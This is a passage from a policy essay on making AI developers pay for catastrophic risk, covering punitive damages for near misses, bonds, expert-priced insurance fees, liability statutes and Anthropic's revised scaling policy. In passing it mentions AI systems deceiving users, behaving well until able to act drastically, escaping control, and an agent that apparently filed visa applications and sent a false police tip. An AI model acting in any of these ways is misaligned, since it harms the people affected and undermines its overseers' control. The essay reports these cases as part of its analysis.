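In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests estimating the probability of catastrophe one path at a time. For each path, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it, and the chance that it would do so if it could. If these were 1 percent and one in ten thousand, the probability of catastrophe by that path would be one in a million. The sum of the expected losses from all the paths would be a minimum, because the evaluators will have missed some paths.

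Weil's formula for one victim's punitive damages, S, is:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected uncompensable harm, which is $100 million here. C_P is the victim's compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer's decision was expected to cause. E_P measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uncompensable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uncompensable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only a tenth. E_A is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

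The last fraction gives a larger share of the money to people whose injuries are most closely tied to the uncompensable risk. Suppose half of the $10 million came from the deception, with an E_P of 1, and half from an ordinary dosage error, with an E_P of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the deceived patients would share about $83 million and the others about $17 million. If the developer had fixed only the dosage error, cutting the uncompensable risk by a fifth, it would still owe $80 million, all to the deceived patients.

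But a developer that prevented every small accident would owe no punitive damages, even if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that developers could have strong incentives to do this. The formula can't prevent it, because it applies only after an accident.

### How often the warnings come

The $100 million award is the right size only if the developer could have been certain that an accident like this would happen. If the chance was 10 percent, the expected compensable harm was $1 million rather than $10 million, and the formula gives total punitive damages of $1 billion. Before the release, the developer would then expect to pay 10 percent of that, or the correct $100 million.

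Weil sometimes skips this step. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he describes a clinical trial that does $10 million of harm and reveals a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. He awards the patients $2 billion, the full expected loss, without considering how likely the $10 million accident was. This would undercharge developers whose systems rarely fail in small ways. Those may be the most worrying systems, because an AI that behaved well until it could do something drastic would cause few small accidents first.

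The table shows what a developer should pay for each near miss if its system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion loss.

| Chance of a near miss | Near misses for every catastrophe | Charge for each near miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 1,000,000 | $100 million |
| 10 percent | 100,000 | $1 billion |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | $100 billion |
| 0.001 percent | 10 | $10 trillion |

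No developer could pay the charge in the last row, so the proposal runs into the problem it was meant to solve. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts this. He writes that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, the damages probably can't deter the most extreme risks, and he would consider requiring official approval before release, as for new drugs.

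Someone also has to choose the probability, and experts will disagree by factors of a hundred or more. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem, since they can't decide how strict a safety rule should be without estimating the risk. He adds that a jury will know more than regulators because it has seen how the system failed. But he wants the jury to estimate the probability a reasonable developer would have assigned when it released the system, not the one that seems right in hindsight. The accident can still help show which dangers that developer would have tested for.

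Weil also says on AXRP that inaccurate juries are acceptable as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. That holds only if developers can pay the highest awards. If a developer with $50 billion is equally likely to face an award of $10 billion or $190 billion, the average award is $100 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $30 billion.

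### What American courts would allow

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks would be unprovable in most AI cases. The Constitution also limits these awards. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an award to a smoker's widow of about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. It held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case.

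This is a serious obstacle for Weil, because nearly all the harm he wants to charge for would fall on people outside the case. The U.S. Supreme Court has let juries consider harm that might have happened, but only to the person suing. It has also said punitive damages are more likely to be constitutional when they are less than ten times the compensation. Punitive damages would be exactly ten times the compensation in the $10 million accident and 200 times in Weil's $1 trillion example.

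State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving developers advance notice of the charge. But he says that, apart from some wrongful death laws, legislatures that change injury law almost always make it harder to sue.

### Forfeiting part of a bond after a near miss

A developer could agree to the same charge by contract. Suppose it has $20 billion in trust when the clinical trial goes wrong. The panel finds that a near miss of this kind had been almost certain and that the system created $100 million of expected uncompensable harm. The trustee pays the patients their $10 million and takes another $100 million from the trust, which is half a percent of the bond. If the panel had put the chance of a near miss at 10 percent, the developer would have forfeited $1 billion.

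The forfeited money needn't go to the patients, who already have their compensation. Weil would send part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety, and a contract could send the whole forfeiture there. The developer should also have to refill the trust, so that a near miss doesn't reduce the money available for a real disaster.

A contract can cover near misses that would never reach a court. The formula multiplies everything by the victim's compensation, so an escape that hurt nobody would produce no award. Under a contract, the panel could charge for the risk directly.

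The limits on punitive damages shouldn't apply, because no jury would be punishing the developer. But the developer might still argue that forfeiting $100 million over a $10 million accident is an unenforceable penalty. The contract would be safer if it set out how the panel estimates the expected loss and described the payment as the price of a risk the developer chose to take. It's hard to know whether a court would agree, since the developer would be paying for a loss that never happened.

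### Developers who would rather not look

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends on them to find those risks. A charge for near misses could make this worse, because developers can hide a near miss more easily than an accident that kills many people.

As with catastrophes, the charge for hiding a near miss must rise as the chance of discovery falls. If outsiders would discover only 4 percent of near misses, a developer that owes $100 million for reporting one should owe at least $2.5 billion for hiding it. The measures proposed earlier for catastrophes, such as storing logs with an independent custodian, matter even more for near misses.

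Penalizing a developer for hiding what it knows doesn't give it a reason to find out more. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm the product might do. The regulator can act only once the product is on sale, and can impose a fine only if there is proof of harm.

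If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, the firm has no reason to investigate, because evidence of harm can only lead to a fine. The firm also has no reason to investigate if the regulator would ban an unexamined product but take all the profit in fines once the harm was known. It investigates only when the evidence could save the product from a ban and leave some profit afterwards. (The model is about products that are hard to change, such as asbestos. A developer that can retrain its model has more reason to look for faults.)

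A near-miss contract should therefore treat untested systems as risky. The panel could assume a high probability for any path to catastrophe that the developer hasn't examined, and lower it when outside testers find good evidence that the risk is smaller. The developer would then pay more for leaving a path untested than for most of the problems testing might reveal.

### A fee set by asking experts

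Trout wants the government to provide compulsory insurance for developers against losses that no private insurer would cover. Each developer would pay a fee based on its risk. If the catastrophe were human extinction, the government would never pay a claim, so the fee matters mainly because it gives the developer a reason to reduce the risk.

The developer in the earlier example has $50 billion to lose and a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance but reduce the developer's expected loss by only $250 million. If the government covered the other $450 billion and charged a fee equal to its expected loss, the developer would pay $4.5 billion a year. The precaution would cut that fee by $2.25 billion, bringing the developer's total saving to $2.5 billion, the same as society's. The fee would create this incentive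 even if no near miss occurred.

The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including people who work for the developers. Survey organizers can normally reward accurate forecasters once the outcome is known, but this doesn't work for a catastrophe that may not happen for centuries or that would leave no one alive to receive the reward.

Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted.

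Suppose experts are asked whether a developer's yearly risk is above 0.1 percent. They all predict that 20 percent will answer yes, but 30 percent do. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. Experts who answered yes score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and those who answered no score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Everyone also takes a small penalty for predicting the wrong shares, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

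This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will expect more people to share that belief than the group as a whole predicts. For that expert, an honest yes is the answer most likely to be more common than the group predicted. The argument requires many respondents who start from similar assumptions and expect one another to be honest.

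Developers' employees have a strong reason to answer dishonestly. In the example, lowering the estimated risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save their company $450 million a year, far more than any plausible survey prize. The government could ignore employees' answers about their own company, but employees might then exaggerate the risks from rival companies. Giving employees only a small share of the answers would limit their influence on the estimate, but would also lose some of the inside knowledge that Trout wants the survey to collect.

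Even an honest survey measures only what experts believe. If none of them understands how a new system might fail, the scoring method will not correct for their ignorance.

Weil is sceptical of a tax on AI risk for a related reason. He argues that a carbon tax works because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two AI systems of the same size can pose very different dangers. If officials could measure the danger accurately before release, they could decide whether to allow the system instead of taxing it. Waiting for a near miss before charging developers provides better information, but it doesn't help with systems that give no warning, which Trout's fee does cover. A government that used both should subtract the fees already paid from any later charge, or developers would pay twice for the same risk.

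Trout would use the fees to support safety research through quadratic financing, which gives extra public money to projects that several contributors fund. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $25 million, the square roots of their contributions in millions add up to 20, so the project receives $400 million, of which $300 million comes from the fees. If one developer gives $100 million alone, the project gets no extra money.

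This suits research that would help every developer, since each would otherwise prefer to let its rivals pay for it. But a developer could get the $300 million for its favourite project by splitting $100 million among four subsidiaries. The rules should therefore count each corporate group as one contributor.

### Whether a fee becomes permission

Figueroa and colleagues note that a fine can work like a pollution permit, which lets a company do harm as long as it pays. Economists usually regard this as an advantage, because the company will go ahead only if the activity is worth more than the harm. But this works only if the price is about right, and nobody can correct the price after extinction.

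Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of earning its developer $100 billion, an expected gain of $50 billion. If the end of the world is counted as a $100 trillion loss, the charge for that risk is $100 million and the developer goes ahead. But 8 billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80,000 trillion, which raises the charge to $80 billion, and the developer stops. Counting future generations would raise it further. The decision depends on the value placed on the end of the world, which no market or survey of engineers can supply.

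An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams argues that only regulation in advance can work for an existential harm, because insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. That regulation would include licences, independent tests and the power to stop a dangerous activity. This is a good objection to relying on a trust fund, but it's weaker against Weil's and Trout's proposals, which charge for the risk before the catastrophe.

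Theory offers some support for both sides. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua find that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary AI accidents can leave society better off when extreme harms are too large for companies to be held fully liable. But when companies can do research aimed specifically at the extreme risk, no liability rule achieves the best result, and Chen and Hua conclude that regulations limiting that risk can do better.

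Charges and prior approval can be used together. Lawfare points out that American drug and medical-device companies face product liability as well as government regulation. The Common Dreams article itself calls for developers to have insurance and compensation funds as a condition of their licences. Weil would let a regulator decide how much insurance a system needs, then allow its release only if the developer could persuade an insurer to provide that much. He adds that any new safety law should state that it doesn't replace liability, because judges might otherwise assume it does.

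When the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, a fee and an approval rule lead to the same decision. If a system had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, the charge at $10 million a life would be $800 trillion, which would effectively ban the system. The two approaches differ when the estimate is low or disputed, because a fee lets the developer proceed while experts argue, whereas an approval rule makes it wait.

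For irreversible harm, waiting is the better default because a delay usually does less harm than an extinction. Waiting also addresses the problem in Figueroa and colleagues' model, because a developer that can't release an untested system has a reason to test it. But approval alone gives the developer little reason to exceed the minimum standard, and a moderate charge for the remaining risk would provide one.

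A voluntary contract could combine a limit on risk with a charge. It would forbid the developer to run any system above a stated level of risk, whatever the developer offered to pay, and charge it for the risk below that level. Nobody could directly check a limit such as one in a million, because no set of tests can establish a probability that small. The contract would instead have to list dangerous abilities and the safeguards that outside testers must confirm before the developer may run a system with those abilities.

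## Getting developers to commit and keeping them to it

A developer could sign such a contract and later want to get out of it. It would be most tempted when cash was short or a rival was pulling ahead, which is also when it might cut corners on safety. How easily it could leave depends on who else can enforce the contract.

| Route | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What withdrawal costs |
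| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pledge | Usually nobody outside the company | The developer | Reputation |
| Term in a contract with a customer, lender or insurer | The other party | The developer and the other party together | A lost sale, early repayment of a loan, or cancelled insurance |
| Condition of a public contract or licence | The government agency | The agency, within its legal powers | The contract, or permission to operate |
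| Statute | Public officials, and victims if the law lets them sue | The legislature | Fines or court orders |

American courts generally don't enforce a promise unless the person who made it got something in return, and future victims give the developer nothing. A developer that announced a $20 billion fund could probably cancel it, although a regulator might sue if the announcement had misled customers or investors. But once the developer has put the money in an irrevocable trust, it can't demand the money back just because it got nothing in return.

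A hospital that uses an AI agent has a reason to demand a pledge from the developer, since patients might sue the hospital if the agent hurt them. But the hospital could later drop the pledge in exchange for a discount. To prevent this, the contract would have to let someone who represents future victims enforce the pledge. Many customers also lack the bargaining power to demand one. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) says frontier developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the model. Lenders are unlikely to help, because they can't be repaid from money in a victims' trust.

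A government could refuse to buy AI from developers that haven't made a pledge. This works only if the government's business is worth more to the developer than the pledge costs. A contract that earned the developer $500 million a year wouldn't justify giving up $1.6 billion a year in returns on a pledged $20 billion. Making the pledge a condition of a licence is more powerful because the developer can't operate without one. Common Dreams supports licences but warns that an administration could use them to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to AI models. A right of appeal and a published method for setting the size of the pledge would reduce that danger.

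A statute binds unwilling developers too, but a legislature can repeal it, and Congress can override a state's law. Money already in an irrevocable trust would normally stay there even if that happened.

### How Anthropic revised its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched safeguards to levels of AI capability, and Anthropic presented it as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with a version that dropped the pledge to pause.

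Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay development in narrower circumstances, such as when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if all those with such models can make strong arguments of their own.

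When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A single company might be unable to provide some safeguards for future models.

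Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original promise was never absolute. The 2023 policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and the second version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would require expensive safeguards or even a pause. A financial trigger gives developers the same temptation to hide evidence.

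Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first but came to think that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi also prefers openly withdrawing a promise to silently breaking it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and says the old policy had pushed it to develop them. A voluntary promise can therefore improve a developer's behaviour for a while, even if the developer later abandons the promise.

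The rules made the promise easy to revise. Anthropic's board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's directors. Nobody outside the company could veto a change. There was no waiting period, and the company could publish a new version as late as the day it took effect. Anthropic issued three more versions by 26 May.

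Williams and Freund say that some people lost trust in the company. But less than nine months later, investors bought more than $107 billion of its shares, so any damage to its reputation did not prevent a record-sized sale.

The argument about rivals is weaker for a financial pledge than for a pause. If Anthropic gave up $1.6 billion a year, it would lose about 2.4 percent of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, while it could lose its place in the market if it paused for long. A developer can also pay out money it has set aside without first solving a technical problem.

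### Terms that would prevent a withdrawal

An irrevocable transfer protects money the developer has already handed over. But in many American states, a court can end an irrevocable trust if the person who created it and all the beneficiaries agree. Nobody knows before a disaster who the victims will be, so someone must be able to refuse on their behalf.

The contract could give this role to a state attorney general or an independent organisation. That representative would have to approve any change that reduced the amount, narrowed the trigger or shortened the period of cover. A duty to consult the representative, like Anthropic's duty to consult its trustees, would not be enough. The representative would also need the right to sue and a budget for lawyers, paid from the trust.

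Anthropic's experience with ambiguous thresholds suggests that some terms will need to change. The developer could be allowed to increase its pledge freely, and the panel that rules on triggers could clarify definitions for future models. Only changes that left victims worse off would need the representative's consent.

The developer should also have to give notice before it stops covering new models. Suppose it gives two years' notice on 1 January 2028. A model released in June 2029 is still covered, but one released in March 2030 is not. If the developer withdraws the 2029 model at the end of 2031, and victims have six years from then to claim, the trustee must keep enough money to cover claims over that model until the end of 2037. Without this continued cover, the developer could release its most dangerous model on the last day of the notice period and take its money back the next day.

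A developer worried about rivals could make its pledge take effect only when, for example, three of its four main competitors sign similar ones. Until then, signing would cost it almost nothing. Once the pledge took effect, a rival's later withdrawal would not release the developer. Anthropic's earlier exception, by contrast, let the company out if a rival fell short. If too few competitors sign, however, the pledge never takes effect.

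### Why a developer might volunteer or refuse

Investors might feel safer if a developer had set money aside for a disaster. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises them to ask whether a company has commissioned an audit of its AI and fixed any faults, and they could also ask how it would pay for a catastrophe. So far they don't seem to insist on such a reserve, since Anthropic completed its share sale after warning that it might face significant uninsured losses.

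Cheaper insurance also gives developers little reason to commit. Suppose an insurer provides $1 billion of cover and charges five times what it expects to pay in claims. If the yearly chance of a disaster that uses up the cover is 1 percent, the premium is $50 million. If the developer's $20 billion is used first, and only half of such disasters are large enough to reach the insurer and exhaust its cover, the premium falls to about $25 million. That saves the developer about $25 million a year, far less than the trust's yearly cost of $1.6 billion.

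A developer may have more to gain by influencing regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the 2026 Illinois law that requires safety audits, according to the Daily Herald. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI also backed California's two audit laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. A mandatory rule is easier to accept than a voluntary promise because rivals must follow it too. But an audit costs far less than locking up $20 billion, so support for audits doesn't show that developers would accept a bond.

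A developer might also refuse because of its directors' duties to shareholders, though the law is unlikely to prevent a reasonable pledge. American courts usually give directors wide discretion over business decisions, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Pressure from shareholders could be harder to resist. Common Dreams argues that once millions of households own a developer's shares through pension and index funds, those investors will oppose attempts to slow it down. They might likewise oppose an expensive pledge.

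Lawyers may warn that victims could cite a pledge in a negligence case as evidence that the developer foresaw the harm. Federal rules of evidence generally bar using a defendant's insurance to prove negligence, but a court might not treat a trust the same way. The contract should state that the pledge admits no fault, although a court may still allow the pledge as evidence. The pledge reveals little new if the developer's prospectus already warns of catastrophic harm.

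A large fund may also attract weak claims. A panel that pays only for a defined catastrophe would reject many of these, but the developer would still have to spend money answering them.

### What the law required in late 2026

None of the main American laws on frontier AI safety makes a developer prove that it could pay for a catastrophe.

| Law or commitment | Position in late 2026 | Main requirement | Proof of ability to pay |
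| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | The state must set criteria for approving expert auditors, whom developers may choose to use | None |
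| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and outside auditing | None reported |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first to require independent safety audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and developers from tying auditors' pay to the result. But the auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's safety and reporting duties, not whether it has money for victims. The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, don't create a compensation fund either. According to Carahsoft, only the state attorney general can seek them.

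Adding financial duties would mean reversing a recent trend. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told reporters the bill focused on transparency rather than liability, unlike his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024 (Fortune (2025)). After signing SB 813, the governor ordered officials to study stronger measures, including auditors based at AI companies and a government-verified "kill switch". Mondaq lists four subjects for the officials' recommendations, and none concerns developers' ability to pay.

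A developer could write a financial pledge into the safety framework it already has to publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements about that compliance, which might give the pledge some legal force. But a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even if the state fined a developer $1 million for breaking the pledge, the developer would save that much in less than six hours by not locking up the $20 billion.

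The White House accord is even weaker. The Associated Press reported in September that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that the companies had agreed to "self-police". Common Dreams describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding.

Federal law has no licensing system for frontier AI to which Congress could attach a bond. Anthropic's draft bill includes incident reports and court-ordered halts, but neither would require a developer to set money aside. An opinion piece in Common Dreams proposes that the Congress convening in January 2027 require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms".

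### Strict liability without a fund

The model ARCH Act would make it easier for victims to win in court. It would impose strict liability by declaring the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design.

Liability would fall on companies that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that develop or control a frontier model. It would be joint and several, so victims could collect full damages from any one frontier developer that had contributed to the harmful model, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. The act would exempt ordinary users, cloud companies, universities and businesses that only build on the model from this liability, and would void contracts that made them cover the developer's liability.

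Suppose a developer with $50 billion publishes a model, and another with $5 billion retrains it and releases the result. The new model causes $30 billion of harm, and a court assigns 80 percent of the responsibility to the second developer. Victims can collect the full $30 billion from the first developer. The second then owes the first $24 billion but can pay at most $5 billion, so the first bears at least $25 billion. The rule protects victims when one developer can't pay its share and a richer one is also responsible. But if the harm were $200 billion, $145 billion would go unpaid even if both developers paid everything they had.

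The Future of Life Institute's bill does not require a bond or insurance to close this gap. It does apply to a parent company that manages the model's development day to day, which makes it harder to avoid paying by using a subsidiary with little money, but it exempts passive investors and lenders. A legislature could add a requirement that developers prove each year that they can pay a stated amount, as ship operators do for oil spills.

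Courts might impose strict liability without a new statute. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts could apply the rule for blasting to advanced AI because care can't remove all the danger. He acknowledges that courts have traditionally used this rule for physical harm, so victims of data theft or financial loss would have a harder case.

### Small and open-weight developers

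A compulsory bond could leave the market to companies rich enough to post one. A $20 billion trust costing $1.6 billion a year would take 2.4 percent of revenue from a developer with $68 billion in annual revenue, but 80 percent from one with $2 billion. With fewer competitors, the remaining developers could charge more or have less reason to improve their safety.

California's SB 53 limits the burden on small companies by applying its most extensive duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold makes sense for reporting rules, but in a financial requirement it would exempt some of the companies least able to pay for a disaster. The California Legislature notes that smaller companies' models may eventually pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

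A better rule would base the amount on what a model can do and how people will use it. A start-up whose model adds little to what an attacker can already do would post nothing, whatever its size. A company whose model can attack power grids would need a large bond even if it had no customers yet. This rule would also answer the governor's objection to the 2024 bill, which he vetoed. According to Xinhua, he objected that the bill set standards by model size without adequately considering whether the system would operate in a high-risk setting.

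This reply doesn't help a small company with an unusually dangerous model. The company could give the model only to a few supervised customers, which might lower the worst-case loss and therefore the bond. It could also ask a larger company to provide the money, but that company would probably want some control in return. A legislature would have to accept some loss of competition or let the company risk causing harm that it can't pay for.

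Open-weight developers can't limit who uses a published model, and other companies can sell access to it without paying them. A rule based on capability would exempt most open models, but the developer of a dangerous one might be unable to afford a bond. It could instead publish a weaker version or wait until defences improved. Researchers and businesses would then lose some of the benefit of examining and running the strongest models themselves, and officials should consider that loss when they set the capability threshold.

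### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, proposes to protect developers that meet private safety standards from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Under the plan, described in *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a government commission would license private bodies to certify developers and audit them each year. Certified developers would lose the protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would never cover harm from a model escaping control.

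Ball thinks competing private bodies would keep up with the technology better than a government agency. But developers could favour a lenient certifier. The commission could revoke that certifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer the certifier had approved. That consequence might make careful developers avoid lenient certifiers, or make the commission reluctant to act against one with many important clients.

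*Liability for Misuse of Models* suggests requiring certifiers to put up their own money, which could compensate victims when the person who misused the model can't pay. It also calls for developers to carry insurance and to lose their protection when damages exceed a threshold. Ball had mentioned $500 million of property damage as one possible limit. The article suggests starting at roughly $48 million to $71 million, which is two to three times the $23.8 million median for American injury awards above $10 million.

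Weil and Arnold object to such exchanges because a protected developer has much less reason to take precautions that the standard doesn't require. They think it would be historically unusual to give up liability in return for measures as light as disclosure and outside checks. Their objection is especially strong for catastrophic misuse, where the attacker can rarely pay and the developer may be the only defendant with money.

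California considered a similar exchange but dropped it. According to Pillsbury, an early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against injury and property claims unless they had engaged in intentional misconduct. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A court may therefore count an audit in a developer's favour but doesn't have to.

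A financial pledge could make the exchange fairer to victims. Suppose a developer puts $20 billion in trust to pay for catastrophic misuse without proof of fault, and in return victims can't sue it for losses the trust has paid. If an attack does $5 billion of harm, the trust pays victims in full without a long trial, and the developer is protected from lawsuits over those losses. If the attack does $200 billion of harm, victims receive $20 billion and can still sue the developer for the other $180 billion.

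## A worked commitment tested on four events

Suppose an invented developer combines several of these arrangements. Every figure in its commitment is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The developer has $20 billion in cash and a billion shares worth $200 each. It puts $5 billion of the cash in escrow with an independent trustee, beyond the reach of its other creditors. It also sponsors a $0.5 billion catastrophe bond. Its founders pledge 100 million of their shares, and four other developers promise $3 billion each. Payment is due if the developer's model causes more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage and lost income, in a single event. A panel decides whether this has happened, without considering whether the developer is legally liable.

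| Source, in order of payment | Value before an event | Value after a serious event | Yearly cost | Whose money it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escrow | $5 billion | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | The developer's |
| Catastrophe bond | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.06 billion | Outside investors' |
| Pledged shares | $20 billion | $8 billion | None | The founders' |
| Promises from four other developers | $12 billion | $12 billion | None | The other developers' |
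| Total | $37.5 billion | $25.5 billion | $0.46 billion | |

The escrow costs $0.4 billion a year at the eight-point gap in returns used earlier. That is 87 percent of the yearly cost, but the escrow provides only a fifth of the money available after an event. The bond's 12 percent coupon is the midpoint of the range that AI Frontiers assumed, though the resulting $60 million a year is six times that proposal's estimate for one developer. The developer has also made the other four developers the same promise in exchange for theirs. If each of them has a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster, the developer should expect to pay them an average of $120 million a year.

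The developer keeps $15 billion in cash outside the commitment. The commitment doesn't cap the developer's liability, so victims can still sue for whatever it leaves unpaid.

| Event | Escrow | Bond | Shares | Other developers | Left unpaid by the commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million breach | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $20 million |
| $4 billion outage | $4 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
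| $35 billion attack | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $1 trillion disaster | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $8 billion | $12 billion | $974.5 billion |

### A $20 million breach

An AI agent breaks into a retailer's systems and copies its customer records. Repairs and lost sales cost the retailer $20 million. This is far below the trigger, so the commitment pays nothing and the retailer has to claim against the developer's other $15 billion. The developer bears the loss if the claim succeeds, but the retailer bears it if the claim fails or if it can't prove which model was responsible.

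An ordinary lawsuit could take a year or more, and the retailer may not know at first whom to sue. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes two incidents in which an Anthropic agent tried to fill out American visa applications and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not tell the governments involved until months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs.

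The developer can easily pay $20 million, but a failing company might not be able to. A high valuation in a good year is weak evidence of how much money will be left for people whose claims fall below a trigger. Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and celebrities, was valued at $1 billion in 2023 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's technology. Character.AI had only preliminary settlements with five families who had sued over harm to their children, and nobody had yet offered to buy the chatbot business, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

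### A $4 billion outage

A faulty model update shuts down thousands of businesses for several days and costs them $4 billion. The trustee pays all of it from the escrow, so the developer bears the loss without drawing on its other cash.

A loss of this size has happened before. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, and projected that cyber insurance would cover no more than 10 to 20 percent of that.

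The escrow pays in full only because the panel ignores legal liability. Delta Air Lines says the outage cost it more than $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyer expects a clause in its contract with Delta to limit any damages to less than $10 million, under 2 percent of that loss, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If the commitment covered only what the developer legally owed, and similar clauses applied to all its customers, the escrow would release less than $80 million for the $4 billion outage.

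Victims could probably get their first payments within weeks and most of the money within about a year. BP began emergency payments 13 days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The claims facility that later took over had paid $4.2 billion by the end of May 2011, nine months after it opened (GAO, *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, 2011). Lawsuits take longer, and in September 2026 an airline passenger was still asking the US Supreme Court to hear his case against CrowdStrike (Curley, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, 2026).

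If the outage were slightly larger, the parties could dispute when the bond has to pay. United Airlines and one of its insurers sued each other over a similar question in July 2026, two years after the CrowdStrike outage. The insurer owes money only once United's losses pass a certain level, and it argues that United must first subtract what it recovered from CrowdStrike and others, according to View from the Wing's *United Wants Insurance To Reimburse Miles And Vouchers From CrowdStrike Outage*. Suppose the AI outage cost $5.3 billion, of which the victims' own insurers had paid $0.5 billion. The trustee could claim $0.3 billion from the bond because the harm exceeded the $5 billion escrow. The bond's investors could reply that they owed nothing because only $4.8 billion remained unpaid. The contract therefore has to specify whether harm is counted before or after the victims' insurers pay.

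The $4 billion outage also leaves only $1 billion in escrow. Unless the developer refills it, victims of the next disaster will depend much more on the founders' shares and the other developers.

### A $35 billion attack

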